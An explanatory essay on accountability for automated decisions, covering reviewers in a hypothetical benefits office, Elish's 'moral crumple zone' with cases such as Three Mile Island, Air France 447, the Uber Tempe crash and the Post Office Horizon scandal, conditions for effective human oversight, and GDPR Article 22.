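# Accountability for automated decisions and the reviewer's power to catch errors

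## What it means to answer for an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a human makes mainly by accepting what software recommends. Public agencies and companies use such decisions to determine who receives a benefit, who gets a job interview, who can borrow money and which treatments an insurer will pay for. Some of the software is artificial intelligence, and some only applies fixed rules that a programmer wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, covers both kinds in its 2025 report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. When an automated decision turns out to be wrong, the organisation can usually name someone who is answerable for it, but it is much less certain that this person could have found and corrected the error.

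In the clearest cases of automated decision-making, no human takes part in the decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, gives the example of a factory worker whose pay for each shift follows automatically from productivity data. Cases are harder when an employee looks at the software's result and clicks a button. UK data protection law has special rules for automated decisions. The definition in the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft update to the earlier guidance, limits these rules to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and lack meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful only if the person can and does influence the outcome.

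Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), which apply to businesses but not government agencies, a human reviewer counts only if he or she knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The EDPS adds that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It says an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations should presume that the tool is an automated decision-maker and plan its oversight accordingly. Two offices could therefore use the same software and the same written procedure, but only the one whose staff had stopped checking the output would be making automated decisions.

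### The benefits office and the people in it

A hypothetical benefits office uses software that goes through recipients' records every week and recommends stopping 2,000 payments. Ten per cent of these recommendations are wrong because the recipient still qualifies. Five reviewers check the recommendations before any payment stops, and each has 30 hours a week for the task.

The company that built and sold the software is the provider, and the office that uses it to decide about people is the deployer. Both terms come from the EU's AI Act. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. It defines a deployer as whoever uses a system under their own authority. An agency that writes its own software can therefore be both.

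The five employees are reviewers, people who check the system's output on individual cases and have at least the formal authority to change it. The EDPS calls such a person an "operator", but the AI Act uses that word for providers, deployers and other firms in the supply chain.

Approving cases is a different job from monitoring a system. A reviewer opens one claimant's file and accepts or rejects one recommendation. A monitor watches the running system, mostly through totals and trends, and might notice that stops in one district have doubled since a software update. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls the first real-time oversight and the second systemic oversight. It adds compliance oversight, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The same employee can do more than one of these jobs, but each catches different errors. A reviewer may miss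 a fault that affects a whole district because it looks unremarkable in any single file, and a monitor who sees only totals cannot tell which claimant still qualifies.

The AI Act provides for both jobs in systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to disregard or reverse its output in a particular case, and to stop the whole system safely. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system in operation, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. These duties do not yet bind the benefits office, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

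The timing of human review also matters. All five reviewers work before the payment stops, but a claimant might instead ask for a person to look at the case afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens while the organisation is making the decision, from human *intervention*, a review that the affected person can request later. In UK law, the right to intervention applies only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If the office's reviewers count as meaningfully involved, its claimants lose that right, so it is important to establish whether the reviewers' involvement is real.

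### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

People often use "accountable" as general praise for an official who behaves openly and fairly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue. He distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can call an official to account. The second concept is more useful for automated decisions because one can check whether such an arrangement exists.

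The standard definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

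The process has three stages. Suppose the benefits office wrongly stops a woman's payment and she complains to an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies. The office first has to tell the ombudsman how the payment came to be stopped. The ombudsman can then ask further questions, such as what the reviewer saw on the screen and how long the check took. Finally, the ombudsman judges whether the office acted properly.

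Scholars have disputed whether the possibility of a penalty belongs in the definition. Bovens thinks it does, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to punish. These consequences range from fines and disciplinary measures to a forced resignation or ruinous publicity, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

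This definition rules out some things that commonly pass for accountability. If the benefits office published its error rate every month, that would be transparency. It might help a forum, but no forum would have to examine the figures and the office would have to justify nothing. Control is also different. A manager who orders reviewers to finish a set number of files a day is directing their conduct in advance, whereas accountability looks back at conduct and asks for reasons. (The prospect of having to explain oneself later does, of course, change how people behave now.)

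Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, given what they did, what they could have known and what they were able to do about it. A forum can demand an explanation from someone who turns out to deserve no blame.

Legal liability is an obligation under the law to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. An organisation can be liable without any finding about a particular employee. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept such corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law, although most European countries exempt public bodies from criminal liability. He adds that courts and auditors often prefer to proceed against the organisation because they then don't have to work out which official did what.

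When a payment is wrongly stopped, the duty to explain the decision, the duty to pay what is owed and the blame can fall on different parties. Suppose a reviewer approved the stop because the software's summary left out a medical certificate. The programme manager may have to explain the case to a tribunal, and the office may owe the claimant her money. The blame, if anyone deserves it, may lie with whoever decided to leave certificates out of the summary.

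### Who might answer for a wrong stop

In the benefits office, there are four main candidates for the answerable role, meaning the post whose holder must explain a decision, put it right and bear consequences for it. The vendor designed the software and knows most about how it fails. The agency head chose to use it and answers to a minister. The programme manager sets the procedure and the number of cases each reviewer handles. The reviewer approved the stop.

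Bovens calls the difficulty of choosing among such people the problem of many hands. A policy crosses many desks before it takes effect, and some of those who shaped it have left by the time it goes wrong. He describes four ways for a forum to proceed:

- *Corporate*: the forum holds the organisation itself to account, as when the claimant sues the office.
- *Hierarchical*: the person at the top answers to the outside world for everything below, and then deals with subordinates internally.
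- *Collective*: the forum may pick any member and hold that person answerable for the whole. Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt, except in small bodies such as a cabinet.
- *Individual*: each person answers in proportion to what he or she actually contributed. Bovens considers this the most adequate morally, and disciplinary tribunals for doctors work this way.

The individual approach requires the most detailed evidence, since someone has to reconstruct who contributed what. All four approaches apply within a single organisation, because Bovens was writing about public bodies, so they leave out the vendor. The office can call the vendor to account if their contract gives it the right to ask, but the claimant has no such contract.

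The opposite difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, is that a public body answers to several forums at once: political bodies, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional associations, and clients or interest groups. They want different information and apply different standards. An auditor might praise the benefits office for saving money in the same month that a court finds it stopped benefits unlawfully.

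### What a reviewer needs in order to catch errors

A reviewer can work as a check on the software only with enough information, time and authority. The reviewer must be able to see enough about the case, and about how the system fails, to tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. The reviewer must also have enough time to examine each case, and must be able to change the outcome without fear of suffering for it at work.

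Researchers group the conditions for oversight somewhat differently, but their lists largely overlap. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as detection followed by intervention. Detection requires that the relevant signs be available and that the person notice them and read them correctly. Intervention requires permission, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible given the time and effort it takes. They warn that if such conditions are missing, an organisation can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The EDPS adopts four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues: a technical means of overriding the system, access to relevant information, the freedom to use the override, and "fitting intentions", a real commitment to reducing the risk to the people affected. The EDPS traces problems with the last condition largely to deadlines,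 cost limits and profit targets. These pressures affect whether a reviewer feels free to say no, so they belong mostly under authority.

Legislators have tended to leave time out of the conditions for human review. California's test mentions interpretation, analysis and authority, and the AI Act's list for deployers mentions competence, training, authority and support. One can read time into "analysis" or "support", but neither text sets a minimum review time.

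A reviewer who has all three may still defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss what it fails to flag, without checking independently. It was documented in aviation long before current AI, and experiments have measured it in several professions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it is the only cognitive bias the Act names. They list causes including tiredness, poor training, heavy workload, screen design, and whether the user has to account for the outcome. The provider controls the screen and the deployer controls most of the rest, yet the Act requires the provider to make reviewers aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of the opposite error, where people become so wary that they reject sound recommendations. In the benefits office, such a reviewer would keep paying people who no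 longer qualify.

No single decision can show that a reviewer is biased, because anyone might have approved one bad stop. Showing bias requires a record of many decisions and someone to examine it, which is one reason to hold audits. An audit is a systematic examination of records and practice against a stated standard, by someone who did not do the work. The deployer's own staff, from outside the team under examination, conduct an internal audit. An independent body conducts an external audit, and a public authority conducts a regulator's audit under its legal powers. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations include a section on audits of this last kind. The EDPS wants regular external audits that cover the people as well as the software, including how far reviewers depend on the software's outputs, whether they form a view before they see the recommendation, and whether they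 have enough time to intervene. Once the AI Act's duties apply, some of the records an audit needs should already exist, since deployers will have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

There are three competing views of the reviewer in an office like this one. The first is that the reviewer often ends up as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher M. C. Elish's term for a human who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. The second is that a reviewer with enough information, time and authority to change a decision does protect the people it affects. The third is that the institution should provide the check, and should have to justify using the system, test it and answer for its errors.

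## The moral crumple zone: blame falls on the person nearest the machine

The first of these views comes from the study of accidents in power stations, aircraft and cars. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside do not take the full force. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that someone who works with an automated system can serve a similar function, absorbing the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation for working properly at the expense of the nearest human.

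### How blame reaches the operator

Elish argues that control of an automated plant or aircraft is shared among the designers who wrote the software and laid out the displays, the managers who decided on maintenance and staffing, the regulators who approved the arrangement, and the operator on duty. The operator's share may be small, but ideas about responsibility still centre on one person. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft. Elish reports that courts have consistently upheld this, although software now does most of the flying.

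The operator's job makes this mismatch worse. Engineers and regulators treat automation as safer than a human until something goes wrong, then expect the human to take over. People do this badly. Elish cites research in which pilots' awareness fell as automation increased and their manual skills declined from disuse. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the handover leads to a crash, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

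News coverage then reinforces the blame on the operator. When reporters write "human error", they generally mean the operator's error, not the designer's, and they publish their first stories long before investigators have finished. Elish argues that these early impressions can carry over into official reports and legal proceedings. This is the least supported step in her argument, because she compares headlines with official reports but does not trace a headline's effect on a verdict. She says her subject is public perception of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability.

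A moral crumple zone can form by accident, from the way the job, the rules and the news coverage combine. Scapegoating, by contrast, is deliberate, as when a company picks a junior employee to take the blame.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve opened and then jammed, and cooling water drained out through it. The operators had no instrument that showed the reactor's water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they concluded that there was too much water in the system. They switched off the emergency pumps that the automatic controls had started, and more than a third of the core melted.

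Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish traces such coverage to press releases from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The President's Commission that investigated the accident agreed that "inappropriate operator action" was the major factor in making it serious. It also listed poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room, which it attributed to the utility, its suppliers and the NRC. It thought all these deficiencies made such an accident eventually inevitable.

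Some people had predicted the operators' mistake. The President's Commission found that an NRC official had pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to err in an incident of this type. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had separately analysed the misleading combination of readings more than a year before the accident. Nobody passed either warning on to the utilities. The press was therefore blaming the operators for misreading signals that others already knew to be misleading. Elish objects to an early passage in the Commission's report that contrasts good equipment with "human failures", but the report's conclusion is much fairer to the operators. The case is therefore better evidence that newspapers blame operators than that inquiries do.

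Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual stall protection. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pointing it down.

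Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but the aircraft's design gave them very confusing signals. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. At its steepest, the aircraft's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

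The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, begins its sequence of events with the ice. It then lists control inputs that destabilised the flight path, and the crew's failure to connect the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for that situation. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports led with the pilots. Elish points to a CNN story that mentioned the known icing problem and the replacements only in its second half.

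In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. The court found that they had been imprudent but saw no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies on 21 May 2026. Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash* reports that the appeal court held them "solely and entirely responsible". It found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines properly, and that Air France had not trained its crews for it. The presiding judge did not rule out errors by the pilots, but said that nothing could be held against them. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum, and both said they would appeal.

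This verdict supports Elish's account of how little the pilots could do, and it counts against any strong claim that blame stays with whoever is blamed first. The BEA's sequence of events includes real mistakes by the crew, which might suggest that the court overcorrected. But the court in effect reasoned that pilots are not at fault for mishandling an extremely complex failure if nobody prepared them for it.

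Elish herself gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses in six known accidents. The screen indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose when it had. The *New York Times* attributed the accidents to a computer mistake, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish offers two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had established the fault, and the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong unless a patient reported pain. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed in the first days after a well-publicised accident, and when they had at least some sign of trouble.

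### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, alone in the car, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains enough detail to compare her part in the crash with her employer's.

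The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to look out for them. The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point, in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if a collision had become unavoidable. An alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

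Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving, partly because their radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

About five months before the crash, Uber removed the second employee from its test cars and gave both jobs to one person. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Their occasional checks still caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

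Vasquez's conduct was also bad. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and a television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact. Her lawyers disputed part of this account, saying that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

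The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all consequences of an inadequate safety culture. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture* quotes the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the actions of both the system and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem". The website Visual Expert calls it surprising that the Board nonetheless singled out Vasquez in its statement of probable cause. The Board had itself written that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as the automation gets more reliable. By law the NTSB does not assign blame, but readers can easily take "probable cause" to mean blame.

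Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault. The county's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to a neighbouring county. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part in a letter of March 2019 and sent the case back. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office did not explain further. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that, with no second employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time, and the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

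Uber faced some consequences. It quickly settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew its test cars from Arizona, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an *Arizona State Law Journal* article. When it resumed testing in Pennsylvania that December, it put a second employee back in each car, installed cameras that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds, stopped suppressing emergency braking and left the Volvo system switched on. Uber, not Vasquez, had the power to make these changes before the crash.

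### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most local branches, had to balance their cash and stock against Horizon's figures. If Horizon showed more money than the branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, so the software's figure worked much like an automated decision about what that person owed. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Many other sub-postmasters paid the supposed shortfalls out of their savings.

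The older standard contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error". In practice, the Post Office assumed that any unexplained shortfall was such a loss. A sub-postmaster who suspected the software had little means of showing it, because branch staff could see their own transactions and some basic reports but not Fujitsu's detailed logs or its records of known faults. Fujitsu's engineers could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. The system had no function for disputing a figure, and a branch had to settle its balance before it could move on to the next accounting period. In criminal trials, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence.

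The sub-postmaster Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that errors in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024.

Elish does not discuss Horizon, and it fits her conditions rather badly. It involved no single dramatic accident and, for most of the period, drew little press attention. The Post Office blamed sub-postmasters one branch at a time, through a contract and private demands for money. Like the Therac-25 technicians, the sub-postmasters could not see the fault, but this did not protect them, probably because the Post Office also controlled the records that could have cleared them. Horizon is closer than any of the crashes to the benefits office, where errors would also appear as ordinary-looking entries in separate files.

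### Experiments on how people divide blame

All these cases are famous partly because they went so wrong, so they cannot show how people usually assign blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car with a primary and a secondary driver killed a pedestrian. In some of these cars, a human and a machine shared control. When only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, as happened in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty software, and suggested that legislators might need to set the safety standards instead.

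In a test closer to Elish's claim, Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, asked whether people assigning blame take into account a driver's reduced ability to intervene. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. If this is right, explaining an operator's limits to the public will not be enough to shift blame away from the operator.

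In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in situations of varying difficulty. People blamed the automated cars more, even in situations that were harder for the machine. This seems to conflict with the other two studies, but here the machine or human was driving alone. The results are compatible if people are harsh on a machine acting by itself and more lenient towards it when a human beside it also made a mistake. That would be bad for reviewers, who are in that human's position. All three studies used imaginary car crashes, though, and we can only guess whether people would judge a wrongly stopped benefit in the same way.

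### Turning the concept into a test

Elish offers the moral crumple zone as a way to describe cases, but one can turn it into a test by listing what the person could have known at the time and what they could have changed, then listing what people blame them for. Any blame that the first list doesn't support is misplaced.

The easiest way to draw up the first list is to ask whether another competent, attentive person in the same seat, with the same screen and the same amount of time, would have caught the error. The NTSB did almost exactly this in Tempe, using braking tests and measurements of how far a driver could see. No sub-postmaster, however careful, could have found a fault in Fujitsu's software from behind a branch counter. At Three Mile Island the operators had full control of the pumps, but their instruments gave them misleading readings.

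An attentive driver would probably have prevented the Tempe crash, so Vasquez bears some blame for looking away. She is not to blame for the missing second employee, the suppressed braking or the disabled Volvo system. The prosecutor was right that Vasquez had one job, but Uber had made her attention almost the only safeguard left.

An attentive person is a problematic standard because monitoring a reliable machine wears attention down. If most people would drift after dozens of uneventful laps, the ideal driver is a poor guide to what one can reasonably demand. How people in that seat actually perform matters too. Uber had caught 18 drivers with only occasional checks, which suggests that Vasquez's lapse was far from unique.

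The benefits reviewer whose software summary left out a medical certificate is at least partly to blame if they were supposed to open the folder containing it and didn't, but not if they had no access to that folder. The office could check whether reviewers have the access they need before anyone loses a payment, by comparing the job description with what each reviewer can see and do on the screen.

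### Objections

Some operators are negligent, as Elish acknowledges. She writes that the actions of the Three Mile Island operators undoubtedly led to the accident and made it worse, and that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable. Her definition of a moral crumple zone applies to people with limited control, but Vasquez had full control over where she looked, so it is hard to call her conviction unjust in itself. The better complaint is that the criminal case ended with her, after a prosecutor had cleared the company in a single sentence.

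A reviewer who approved hundreds of files without opening them might try to escape blame by claiming to be a moral crumple zone. The two lists largely guard against this, because the reviewer would have to point to something he or she could not see or could not change. The case is harder when a reviewer knows the check is hopeless and keeps signing anyway. That reviewer is not to blame for errors that nobody in the post could catch, but may be to blame for certifying a check that did not happen, at least if it was safe to speak up.

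Elish's evidence also can't show how common the pattern is, because she chose well-known accidents that illustrate it. The Therac-25 lawsuits and the 2026 Air France verdict show that companies can be blamed too. The experiments make a general tendency more plausible, but they don't measure how often it occurs in real cases.

The concept's most serious limitation is that it describes where blame goes after a failure but not who ought to answer for it. Elish calls it a "provocation" and leaves theories of liability aside. Showing that the operator should not be blamed does not identify who should be, particularly where many people each contributed a little. After the Air France verdict, the father of one victim was outraged that no executive had been held accountable, although the court had found two companies guilty.

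Even so, if the trouble is a mismatch between control and responsibility, an organisation has two options. It can give the nearest person enough control to justify the responsibility, or stop relying on that person as the safeguard. Elish notes that Google's self-driving car programme changed its focus after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a human in an emergency. The benefits office can more easily try the first option, because its reviewers do not have to act within seconds.

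## The case for a human reviewer with real power to change the decision

Giving reviewers more control makes sense only if they can contribute something the software cannot. Supporters of human review argue that a person can notice relevant facts missing from the data, listen to the claimant, and give reasons that others can examine.

### What a person can add

Software usually decides from a fixed set of fields, chosen by someone who had to guess what would matter. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, gives examples of what such a guess can miss. Fraud-detection software might flag an enormous sum that a person would immediately recognise as a misplaced comma. It might also draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is secret for their protection. Monitoring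 software in a warehouse might mark an employee as underperforming for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment.

A reviewer who knows one relevant fact that the software lacks can correct these errors, even if the software is better at its own task. In the benefits office, 200 of the 2,000 weekly recommendations are wrong. Even if the reviewers were worse than the software at predicting eligibility from the same records, they would protect claimants if they recognised many of the 200 without also rejecting many of the 1,800 correct recommendations. The office should therefore give reviewers information that the software lacks. If they see only what the software used, they can do little except repeat its calculation more slowly.

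A programmer could add a rule about secret addresses, which would be better than relying on reviewers because it would fix every such file at once. But somebody first has to notice the problem. Reviewers are most useful for circumstances so unusual that nobody has written a rule for them.

Other facts are not in any record. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) describes a civil servant who used to assess a family's finances by talking to them at home, until the visit was replaced by an online form, which collects only answers to set questions. A benefits reviewer can phone a claimant to ask why a medical certificate is missing, and might learn that her doctor sent it to another department. The call can also distress the claimant, so the authority wants organisations to train reviewers in when to ask for more information and what the alternatives are.

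Accountability, in Bovens's sense, depends on someone being able to explain the decision. A claimant learns almost nothing from a risk score of 0.5. If a reviewer writes that the claimant's certificate expired in March and that the claimant confirmed having no newer one, the claimant can dispute those reasons and an ombudsman can check them. But human judgement can be hard to put into words. The Dutch authority imagines an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, while an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer may back down because a number is easier to defend than an impression, even though only the interviewer has met the applicant.

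Reviewers also have prejudices, and the Dutch authority accepts that removing these can be a good reason to use an algorithm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on whether human review improves decisions as mixed. It cites studies in which operators caught a system's mistakes, and others in which people accepted wrong outputs or overrode right ones. It also notes the irony that organisations often buy such systems to outperform human experts, then appoint those same experts to supervise them. Critics such as the researcher Ben Green want evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. Sterz and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss human oversight, because few people have said clearly what would make it effective.

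### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably prevent a harm if some available action would prevent it and the person knows about the danger and the action, is able to act, and is willing to act. They therefore consider an overseer effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

*Causal power* is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas an admissions officer who uses software to assess applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a broken stop button or an action that the workplace ignores by default. The benefits reviewers would have a pseudo-option if clicking "reject" sent the file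 back to the same software, which then stopped the payment a week later.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to choose the right action. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what might go wrong, how to intervene and what effect intervening would have. They don't need perfect knowledge, but they may need more than technical knowledge, because some risks are only apparent to a person who understands the social or cultural setting.

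*Self-control* is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, such as monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles. Uber's arrangement in Tempe may not have met this condition.

*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who supervised an admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use the override to turn away highly ranked applicants of colour. Sterz and colleagues also give the less extreme example of a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and correct unfairness in the software's ranking. The manager may be reluctant to invite people the software ranked lower, even if the ranking was unfair to them.

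Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility, so they can equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This connects the case for reviewers with Elish's complaint about misplaced blame, because giving a reviewer access to a missing certificate would both create a working safeguard and make it fair to hold the reviewer responsible for using it. Under their account, several people can share responsibility, so a reviewer's power to reject a recommendation does not excuse a manager who sets an impossible workload.

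*Don't blame me* (2026) supports part of this account with an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding concerns people's sense of their own part in a failure and does not show that a meaningful choice helps them catch errors.

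All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. This makes the account adaptable, but an office could also set the bar low and declare its reviewers effective. They list 16 factors that can help or hinder an overseer. For example, training can help with all four conditions, while time pressure can reduce what the overseer knows and can do. They acknowledge that much of this list still needs empirical research. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same conditions to the design of jobs and screens. It suggests that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, although designers may not be able to stop someone with a conflict of interest.

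Limiting the reviewer's power can sometimes improve decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique in which software proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, decisions were more accurate when people had to choose from the set. This restriction makes sense if the person and the software work from the same information, but it would be a mistake in the benefits office, where the reviewer may know something that makes every answer in the set wrong.

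### Article 22 and the rule against token review

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a prohibition in principle in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on an exception must still protect the person's rights, including the rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision.

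The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to place someone between the software and the decision, even if that person does nothing useful. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes guidelines on Article 22 from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators. The guidelines state that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". They also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. If the benefits reviewers merely clicked "approve", the office would need one of the three exceptions.

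The EU has not amended Article 22 but may do so. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments negotiated their own version in the Council of the EU. An early draft seemed to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, found that the May 2026 text kept most of the Commission's rewrite but restored the words "right not to be subject".

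The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has also adopted a position. It had not done so by late November, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The existing Article 22 remains fully in force until the two sides agree.

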